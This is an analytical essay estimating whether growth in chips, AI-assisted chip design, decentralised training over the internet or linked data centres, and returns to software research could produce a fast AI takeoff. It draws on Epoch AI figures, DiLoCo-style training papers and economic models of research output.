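Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute.

Part of the extra cost comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Spending per day of training must therefore have grown about 2.5-fold, which gives three factors:

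growth in training compute = 1.49 (performance per dollar) × 2.5 (spending per day) × 1.4 (length of run) ≈ 5.2

On a logarithmic scale, better value for money in hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI reached a similar result by counting hardware instead of dollars. Since 2018, speed per chip has grown by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by a factor of 1.69 and the length of training runs by a factor of 1.53, so faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth.

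Suppose that chips started to improve twice as fast, with performance per dollar doubling every ten months. Performance per dollar would then grow 2.2-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold. If the other factors still contributed about 3.4-fold (5 / 1.49), compute would grow about 7.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold. (Using Moore's two-year doubling as the starting point gives about 7-fold.) With algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 19-fold a year instead of 12.5-fold. If a tenfold gain counts as one year of normal progress, the pace would rise from 1.1 years of progress per year to 1.3.

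A hardware-driven fast takeoff needs 400-fold growth in training compute. With the other factors unchanged, performance per dollar would have to rise about 120-fold in a year to supply it, doubling every seven or eight weeks. A company could spend more instead, but the supply of chips would then become the limit.

The length of training runs, one of the three factors, may soon stop growing. If a run takes too long, a rival can start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach this length around 2027, though it might be as late as 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. Hardware progress would have to speed up considerably to maintain the present trend.

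### How large one training run can get

Even with enough chips, a single training run might be too large for them to work on efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which describes a 2024 analysis by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, estimates that this becomes a serious problem at 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run, which is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

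A bigger run needs more chips, so each chip handles a smaller piece of every calculation. When a chip multiplies two square matrices, halving their width cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. If the pieces are small enough, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, and the chips are idle much of the time. A faster chip can make this worse if its memory and links don't speed up as much as its arithmetic, which is why the largest efficient run was smaller on the H100 than on the older A100.

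At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP there is a harder limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Training goes in steps, each of which uses one batch of text to update the model, and a step can't start until the last one has finished. The largest model that fits within a given training time is roughly

N = t × B / (80 × L × d)

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), t the training time, B the number of tokens (word fragments) in a batch, L the number of layers and d the delay each time the chips exchange results.

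Epoch AI's example assumes 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds each time the chips exchange results, which limits a three-month run to about 400 trillion parameters. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would train on 8 × 10^15 tokens in 2 billion steps, leaving about 4 milliseconds for each step. The chips have to exchange results 480 times per step, and the delays alone take 4.3 milliseconds, so adding chips wouldn't help.

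Training compute rises with the square of N, so cutting the delay by a factor of ten would raise the wall a hundredfold, and training for nine months instead of three would raise it ninefold. But delays have improved less since 2017 than any other important aspect of the hardware, so Epoch AI thinks larger batches are the more promising solution. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch usually adds little. That size seems to grow with training data, and according to one 2024 estimate it grows fast enough to raise the efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

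Newer hardware has probably helped with the lower limit, though it isn't clear how much. Racks that closely link 72 chips let developers divide a calculation among more chips without using slower connections. But arithmetic per chip has risen about eightfold since the H100, while the speed of the links has risen only fourfold, so the ratio between them, which was already a problem for the H100, has not improved. There is even less reason to think that the latency wall has moved.

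For now, other limits constrain training runs first. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and would need about 13 months at 40% utilisation to reach the efficient limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, developers will reach that limit in late 2027. A sudden 400-fold increase over Grok 4 would require 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten times the limit. The hypothetical run described earlier, on all the world's chips, would also exceed the limit at 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, so the assumed 40% utilisation was probably too high.

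These limits apply to a single training run. A developer can still use any number of chips for separate experiments or to run copies of a finished model.

### AI that helps to design chips

Better AI could help design better chips, which would then train better AI. In 2021, Google researchers reported that their AI could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Google has used the method for its TPUs, but other researchers dispute whether it beats ordinary commercial software. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test programs, found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for a future TPU. These are useful contributions to parts of a design, but designing a whole leading chip is a much bigger job.

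The loop is also slow. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in July that developing a new manufacturing process and bringing it to high-volume production takes five to seven years (TrendForce, 2026). Nvidia introduces a new chip architecture about every two years and updates its products every year. It has also shortened the development cycle of its central processors from four years to two, probably by adding a second design team, Tom's Hardware suggests. A second team wouldn't necessarily make design faster, because two teams taking turns can release a chip every two years even if each design takes four.

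Even if AI cut design time to zero, making and installing chips would still take four months, allowing only three rounds of hardware improvement a year. For hardware to produce a fast takeoff, each round would have to increase chip performance per dollar about fivefold. The step from the H100 to the GB300 took three years and increased it 2.3-fold. Rounds of software improvement are much faster because AI researchers can test a change to a program within hours and copy it to every chip they own.

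AI chip design could still matter because better designs can bring large gains without new factories, as the GB300 did on an existing manufacturing process. Lower prices could also help. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a company that could design an equally good chip and buy it at cost would get four times as many chips for its money. Google already gets some of this benefit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, mainly because Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than Nvidia.

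In a very favourable case, an AI developer might get both the fourfold saving and a 2.3-fold better design in one year, for a ninefold gain in compute per dollar. If its spending and run length grew as usual, its training compute would rise about 31-fold. Algorithms would then have to improve 32-fold for a fast takeoff, rather than 200-fold if training compute grew at its usual rate. The developer would still need scarce wafers and memory, so it probably couldn't get the whole gain that quickly.

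Specialised chips could also help by running models faster. The Groq chips that Nvidia now sells for this purpose read their memory at 150 terabytes a second, nearly seven times as fast as Rubin, but each holds only 500 megabytes. If AI could design a chip around one particular model, copies of that model might do research much faster. This would speed up the software loop, even if the hardware couldn't produce a fast takeoff by itself.

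### How much faster progress would have to be

Performance per dollar should be measured across all chips sold, corrected for precision, and over a longer period than buyers take to switch to a new generation. If it doubled every year from mid-2024 until the end of 2027, Blackwell alone could no longer explain the growth, and the pace of hardware progress would have changed. Even then, training compute would grow only about 6.7-fold a year, so the change would be weak evidence of a fast takeoff.

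A fourfold rise in four quarters would be much stronger evidence, because that is about twice the fastest pace since 2023. Training compute would grow about 13-fold, which, combined with normal progress in algorithms, would amount to 1.5 years of progress in one year. A hardware-driven fast takeoff would require a fourfold rise roughly every 15 weeks for a whole year, which is very unlikely because chips take longer than that to make and install.

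The time from the start of a design to working chips could give an earlier warning than average sales, which a new chip takes several quarters to affect. One company finishing a simple chip in six months would mean little. If a leading developer finished two chips in a row that quickly, and each at least doubled the real training speed per dollar, AI would probably have removed much of the delay in design. Manufacturing would still take months, which would keep the hardware loop slower than the software one.

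## Judging advances in decentralised training

In decentralised training, machines at many sites train one model together over links far slower than those inside a data centre. The largest run over the public internet reported by March 2026 used about a thousandth of the computing power that went into Grok 4. Better methods would let developers put more of the world's existing chips into a single run. But that would be a one-time gain, too small to cause a fast takeoff by itself.

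### Why slow links hinder training

The simplest way to divide a training run is to give every site a full copy of the model and a share of each batch of text. Each site computes a gradient, which lists how every parameter should change to fit its text better. The sites average their gradients, update the model and start on the next batch. Since the gradient has one number for every parameter, sites training a bigger model have to send more data after every batch.

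Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per parameter, sending one gradient and receiving the average would take about 8 days. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 235,000 updates with 63 million tokens per batch. At 8 days per update, training would take about 5,000 years, even if the computation took no time.

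A faster internet connection doesn't come close to solving this. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports speeds of hundreds of megabits a second for ordinary internet links, compared with hundreds of gigabits inside data centres. At 600 megabits a second, the example would still take 500 years.

### Local steps, then a shared update

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others. One round of their method goes like this:

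1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, whose parameters are θ.
2. Site i trains its copy on its own data for H steps, which gives new parameters θ_i.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved, θ − θ_i, and sends the result.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model. The update also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which is called momentum.
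5. Every site receives the updated model, and the next round begins.

With H at 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often, so the 5,000 years in the example fall to 10. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and compute, so DiLoCo did no worse in this test. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

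Decentralised training becomes less effective as the number of sites grows. Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) reports that the sites' updates are almost at right angles to one another, so the average of 16 updates is only about a quarter as long as each one. Averaging lengths and directions separately corrects the length, and in a test with 16 sites this raised a small model's average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6. The same model scored 37.6 with eight sites.

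Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites (about 8^4.4) would need 1.5^4.4, or roughly 6, times the compute of a centralised run. At that rate, 10,000 machines spread across those sites would achieve about as much as 1,700 in one building.

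The factor of 6 is only a naive extrapolation, and some evidence suggests it is too high while other evidence suggests it is too low. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that the penalty shrinks as models grow. With eight copies, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model's loss was slightly lower than in ordinary training.

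However, Douillard and colleagues also tried 64 sites, which together used eight times the data and compute of eight sites, and perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. Ordinary training made much better use of an eightfold increase in compute. Running eight times as many updates on one site's worth of chips lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 14.72. The model was small and may have had little left to gain, but the result is a bad sign for networks of thousands of machines. None of these experiments went beyond 64 sites.

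### Sending less and waiting less

Sites can also shrink each message by rounding the numbers in it. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, using 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the loss by only 0.09%, while 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%. Rounding alone therefore seems to work only down to about 4 bits.

Another way is to send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes in each block. A change took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position in the block, instead of the usual 32 bits:

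compression = (4,096 / 64) × (32 / 14) ≈ 146

Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. This method, called error feedback, probably explains how Covenant-72B could train with 2-bit numbers when plain rounding to 2 bits worked so badly.

Smaller messages can also let each site exchange data with more of the others. *SPICE* (2026) reports that when bandwidth is tight, sending fewer numbers to more sites trains a better model than the reverse. It also reports that this approach reduces how much quality falls as more copies of the model are added.

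The last way to reduce the bandwidth needed is to keep training while messages are in transit. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of the method, splits the model into fragments and synchronises one at a time. A site sends a fragment, continues training and receives the updated fragment a few steps later. The drawback is that the site works with a slightly outdated model in the meantime. The Decoupled DiLoCo team calculated the bandwidth that eight data centres would need to keep their chips busy 90% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model at one step per second. Ordinary training would need 183 gigabits a second, while their method would need 3, or 0.75 with 4-bit numbers.

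Epoch AI estimated how much these savings could scale up the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024. That run used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit numbers. Sending a quarter as many numbers, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times larger. Since a larger model also needs more data, training it would take about 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with training could double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. The total would be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's training compute. Nobody has shown that the savings combine this well, and each may slightly reduce the model's quality.

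### Splitting the model across machines

In DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory for the whole model. At 16 bits per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes before training begins, far more than a gaming card holds. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which is meant for single chips on home connections, uses a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

The alternative is to put different layers of the model on different machines. Each machine processes the text with its own layers and passes the intermediate results to the next. This method works better for larger models, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data that leaves it but quadruples the arithmetic inside it. The company Pluralis also compresses the intermediate results by up to 100 times, according to Epoch AI, and has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines this way. *Unextractable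 Protocol Models* (2026) suggests that progress on decentralised training may be further along than many researchers realise.

Long documents make decentralised training harder still, because machines that hold different parts of a text have to exchange data constantly. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026), eight chips processing texts of 132,000 tokens ran more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit links than over 100-gigabit ones. With compression, an 800-million-parameter model trained over the slow links matched one trained over the fast links. This greatly reduced the bandwidth needed, but the model was only about a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

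### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, is easier to distribute. Most of the work is generating attempted solutions, which machines can do without contacting one another. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines use a copy of the model that is a few updates old (often two to five), while a central group of chips trains on the attempts that have already arrived. Attempts from an older copy are slightly less relevant to the current model, so the central chips need some extra computation to correct for this.

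Prime Intellect used decentralised training for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 nodes generated the model's attempts at tasks, using about four times as much compute as the chips that did the training. So about 80% of the compute could be located almost anywhere. But the company trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

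### The size of the largest internet runs

Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026 the company Covenant AI and its partners reported Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind, but Grok 4 used about a thousand times as much compute.

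Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, and a scoring system checked whether each contribution improved the model before including it. But each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips rather than gaming cards. At most 20 sites contributed to any one round, so a typical round used perhaps 400 H100-equivalents.

Sites trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues say that no site exceeded 500 megabits a second for downloads or 110 for uploads. That is hard to reconcile with a 70-second exchange, because one site's update is about 2 gigabytes even after 146-fold compression, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits a second would take ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a site's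 eight chips, but then a site would have needed about 4 gigabits a second, much more than most homes have.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Covenant-72B probably had better data, so we can't infer much from these scores about how much compute the slow links wasted. They do show that a model of this size can be trained over the internet without anything going badly wrong.

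Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, probably ran about 4,000 times slower than a frontier data centre. Epoch AI put the gap at about 300 times, having estimated that Templar ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate, the whole training run would have taken six days. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues give imply that it took nearly three months, at about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The lower rate also fits Epoch AI's statement that networks would have to grow 30-fold to match the largest volunteer computing project.

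### When internet training could catch up

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training grew fivefold. The gap would therefore shrink by a factor of 4 each year:

years to catch up = log(gap) / log(20 / 5)

A 1,000-fold gap between decentralised and frontier training runs would take 5.0 years to close. Epoch AI's estimate of five and a half years would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold. If frontier runs grew fivefold a year after Grok 4, the gap was about 3,000-fold when Covenant-72B came out and would close 5.8 years later, in late 2031 or early 2032.

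That assumes decentralised runs can keep growing 20-fold a year, but much of the past growth started from tiny experiments. Between the INTELLECT-1 report in December 2024 and the Covenant-72B report in March 2026, the largest run grew eightfold, or only about fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but at that rate decentralised training would never catch up.

Past projects give some idea of how large a network could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. The equipment behind Bitcoin, whose owners earn money by running it, is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. The table starts from Covenant-72B in March 2026, with assumed growth of 20-fold a year for internet runs and fivefold a year for frontier runs.

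| Network the size of | Largest run it could do | Time to reach that size | Frontier run by then | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding@home | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 years | 1 × 10^28 FLOP | About 500-fold |
| Bitcoin | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 years | 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP | About 50-fold |

Neither network would catch up before it stopped growing. Both figures are also generous, because Folding@home's machines worked on separate pieces of a problem and hardly needed to communicate, while Bitcoin's chips can't train AI, so someone would have to spend the $30 billion again on chips that can. Idle AI chips are a more natural source, but their owners would want to be paid, and a company that can pay for that many chips can usually get better results by putting them in one place.

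Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, considers the internet too slow and unreliable for frontier training. In its own study, Epoch AI is more optimistic about internet connections and expects the shortage of chips to be the real obstacle. I find the study more convincing, because communication took up only about 5% of Covenant-72B's training time, while the run used a tiny fraction of the chips that one leading company owns.

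### Large companies linking their own sites

A company that controls its sites can lay its own fibre between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that uses 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. About 4,800 km of fibre would join the sites, carrying 6 petabits a second between neighbours, 100 million times the speed of the home connection in the DeepSeek-V3 example. In 100 days the run would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as many as Grok 4's training run.

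The model in this design trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, for a total of 1.8 million updates. Each update must take about 4.8 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to cover the whole network, and sending the gradients takes about 0.2 seconds more. Even if every chip stopped work during each exchange, the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. The sites would synchronise after every batch, so the model would lose no quality compared with ordinary training.

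These results depend heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. If batches larger than DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens turned out not to help, the sites would have only 0.27 seconds per update. Waiting for each exchange would then make the run about 80% longer. The company could avoid most of the waiting by using DiLoCo, but would lose some quality. Epoch AI also assumes the company has already solved the problem of moving data between chips within each site.

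Companies already do some decentralised training. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. According to the chip analyst Dylan Patel, Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. But Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of a gigawatt or more before they rely on distant ones, because a single site is simpler to run and lets them adopt training methods that need more communication.

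In 2026 Google tested a training method that needs much less fibre. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The team's paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run across several regions would arrange for more bandwidth in advance.

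The more important advance is that sites no longer have to wait for one another. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, one broken or slow site could hold up the others. In the new version, each site sends its fragments to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and waits briefly for late ones only if there is time to spare. The program gives more weight to sites that have processed more text since the last exchange.

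This matters for very large runs because chips fail so often. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations at that size, eight decoupled groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work. The figure for conventional training was 58% when it could drop broken machines and 27% when it couldn't. If real clusters behaved the same way, going from 58% to 88% would be like getting about 50% more chips.

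In real tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method matched the quality of ordinary training, with average scores of 68.0 against 67.8 on text and 55.3 against 56.2 on images. The team used only about a thousand real chips, so the results for a million chips depend on the simulation's failure model.

### How much this could speed up a takeoff

Linking data centres lets a company train a larger model than it could in its largest data centre alone. If that data centre holds a quarter of the company's chips, the largest training run can grow fourfold, a one-time gain equal to about 0.6 years of normal progress.

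Even a perfect method of decentralised training wouldn't produce a fast takeoff. A run on all 31 million H100-equivalents now in operation would be only about 21 times larger than one on Colossus 2, the largest known data centre. Multiplied by the tenfold growth in effective compute of a normal year, that gives a 210-fold gain, or 2.3 years of progress in one year. The gain from a real method would be smaller because it would waste some of the chips.

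Linking sites is more likely to keep the growth of training runs from slowing than to speed it up. Training runs could continue to grow at their current pace of fivefold a year even if no single place could supply enough electricity. Powerful AI would then arrive sooner than if growth stalled.

Decentralised training could contribute more to a takeoff that had already started for another reason. The earlier estimate was that, if the first human-level AI took 10^26 FLOP, training its next three successors would take 104 days, instead of five years on OpenAI's chips alone. That estimate assumed that one training run could use chips all over the world. Good decentralised training would make this possible, though the developer would still have to persuade or pay the chips' other owners to let it use them.

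Volunteers pooling small machines would have much less effect on the pace. Their runs are far behind the frontier, so a tenfold improvement would not change the most capable AI. They also wouldn't have much advantage if human-level AI turned out to need very little compute. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take Templar's network almost six months, while a company with a thousand H100s could do it in one month. Pooling would mainly give more groups access to fairly strong models. It would also weaken any rules that governments enforce at large data centres, because training could happen elsewhere.

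### A shift towards search

Scattered machines would be more useful for AI training if they needed to communicate less with each other. The essayist Gwern Branwen discusses this possibility in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*. Training might come to consist mostly of search, in which a model explores many lines of reasoning and then learns from the ones that work. Different machines can explore different lines without exchanging anything until they finish. Volunteers' computers already help the chess program Stockfish and the Go program Leela Zero in this way.

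Branwen thinks the owners of giant data centres would lose little, having perhaps overpaid by 20%. But small groups could compete by pooling their hardware, and models could become much more capable as soon as someone gave them more compute. Scattered chips could do most to speed up a takeoff in this case, because adding machines would produce more good examples to learn from, a better model would produce better examples, and slow connections between machines would hardly matter. INTELLECT-2 was a small step in this direction.

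There are two reasons for caution. Someone still has to train the model on the results of the search, which requires fast links unless the training uses something like DiLoCo. The search also has to find answers that a computer can check, which is much easier in mathematics or programming than in judging which research project to pursue.

Training could instead become highly serial, with each small step depending on the one before, though Branwen gives this a probability below 25%. A few dozen or a few hundred closely linked chips might then do all the useful work, and extra machines would only add delay. Distant machines could still run finished models, but advances in decentralised training would hardly affect takeoff speed.

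### What would count as a breakthrough

A new compute record isn't enough evidence by itself, because the largest internet training run would reach about 10^25 FLOP by March 2027 and 2 × 10^26 a year later if the 20-fold annual trend simply continued. A higher compression ratio is even weaker evidence, because communication already takes little of the training time. For example, *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* reports more than 40 times the throughput of uncompressed training over slow links, but for adapting existing models rather than training from scratch.

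A breakthrough in training over the internet would be a run of 10^26 FLOP by early 2027, across at least a thousand sites, that needed less than 1.5 times the compute of a centralised run on the same data. It would show that the penalty for using many sites is much smaller than the naive extrapolation suggests, and that someone can assemble over a hundred times as much computing power as Templar had.

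For a large company, the equivalent would be training a leading model on chips at distant sites with ten times the combined capacity of the largest single data centre, using less than 10% more compute. That could add a year's worth of progress to the usual year's. Another tenfold increase in the company's pool of chips within the following year would be stronger evidence of a coming fast takeoff, because repeated gains would raise the growth rate as well as the level.

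Researchers could get an early indication much more cheaply by training the same model on the same data with 8, 64 and 512 copies and measuring how much extra compute each run needs to reach the same quality. If each eightfold increase in copies multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5 or more, scattered networks will stay well behind data centres with the same number of chips. If the compute needed levels off after 64 copies, including for models with tens of billions of parameters, the main thing left to watch would be how many chips people are willing to pool.

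## Working out whether AI research can accelerate on fixed hardware

More chips, better chips and linked data centres would probably not produce a fast takeoff unless software also improved much faster than usual. If AI systems that do AI research can speed up software progress that much on existing chips, slow chip sales are little evidence against a fast takeoff. If those systems soon run short of computing power for experiments, the speed of a takeoff depends largely on the supply of chips, and a surge in that supply is a more serious warning.

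Whether AI research can accelerate on fixed hardware depends on how much software improves for a given amount of extra research, and on how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. For each of these, some published estimates are above the critical value and others are below it.

### Returns to software research

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles each time the total research done doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when it has improved in some other way that helps research as much. If researchers have put in 1,000 person-years, and the next 1,000 make software four times as good, r is 2.

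Once AI does the research, better software also means more research. Suppose that twice as much software does twice as much research each month. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and has twice the labour to do it. If the first doubling takes eight months, the next ones go like this:

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Months for successive doublings |
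| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 8, 5.7, 4, 2.8, 2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 |

If r is 2, labour grows faster than difficulty, so progress speeds up. The whole infinite series would finish in about 27 months, which is the singular growth that Ord doubts could happen in practice. If r is 0.5, difficulty grows faster and progress slows.

Real researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for experiments, which makes both effects gentler. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a second parameter, p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the number of researchers suddenly doubles:

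next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Their median estimate for p is 0.3. At that value, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before when r is 2, and 123% as long when r is 0.5.

A takeoff would also start at a faster pace because research would speed up when AI first took it over. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–24, with a median of 8. They take software's recent doubling time to be three months, so the median speed-up would shorten it to about 11 days.

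On fixed chips, three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. With a first doubling time of 11 days and p at 0.3, the 24 doublings would take about six months if r stayed at 1.2, nine months if it stayed at 1, and just under a year if it stayed at 0.9. So a fast takeoff doesn't require r to be above 1 if the head start is large enough. If the head start were only twofold, each of these times would be four times as long, and even an r of 1.2 would not produce a fast takeoff.

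### How researchers estimate r

Davidson and Houlden start from image recognition, which has the best data. There, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Up, because efficient training also buys more capable AI | 2.8 |
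| Up, for improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Down, because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Down, because researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Down, because the remaining improvements get harder to find | 1.2 |

They put the range at 0.4 to 3.6, and a small change to one step can move the median across the threshold. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The table uses 2. Using 1.7 instead would give a final estimate of 1.0, and using 2.5 would give 1.5.

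Their model also lowers r steadily as software approaches the best physically possible, which they estimate is 6 to 16 years of normal progress away. In the median case, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after a sixth of that distance, or a little under two years of progress. This largely explains why they consider foom much less likely than a fast takeoff. If r stayed at 1.2, ten years of progress would take about ten months.

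Other estimates are inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. That estimate measures research effort by the number of published papers on language processing, so it misses ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, depends on residual connections, a technique that owes a great deal to work on image recognition.

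### Counting compute as a research input

AI companies were hiring researchers and buying chips for experiments at the same time. An estimate based only on the number of researchers therefore attributes to them progress that partly came from the chips. On fixed hardware, the chips' contribution would stop growing.

OpenAI's figures since the release of ChatGPT show how much this could matter. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while training efficiency improved about threefold. In natural logarithms, efficiency grew by 1.1 a year and effort by 1.15:

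returns to total research effort = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

If the number of chips stops growing, only labour can increase, and labour makes up a third of the effort. The returns that matter for a software intelligence explosion are then about 0.3. The same correction reduces the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for image recognition from 1.26 to 0.42, so all three are below 1.

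Davidson and Houlden also make this correction, but they reduce r by only a quarter (from 4 to 3) rather than by two-thirds. They argue that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies can't run more of these than they used to because training runs have grown too, so the extra chips have contributed less than their cost suggests. If they had reduced r by two-thirds, their final estimate would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

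The two-thirds figure also rests on the strong assumption that a company's spending shows how much each input contributes. This is true only if the company has chosen the best mix of chips and people, and only for mixes close to the present one. A company with millions of AI researchers would have a very different mix.

### A ceiling on research output

Economists usually describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research it is

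Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is research output, which sets the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour from people and AI, and α is the weight on compute. The substitution parameter ρ shows how easily one input can replace the other. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose the weights are equal and K, L and Y all start at 1. If ρ is −0.4 and labour grows without limit while K stays fixed, L^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches 0.5^(1/−0.4) = 2^2.5, or about 5.7. More or smarter AI researchers could not raise output above that cap. If ρ is −0.2, the cap is 2^5 = 32. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^0.5 × L^0.5, and output has no cap.

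| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 900 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 110 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 1,000 | None |

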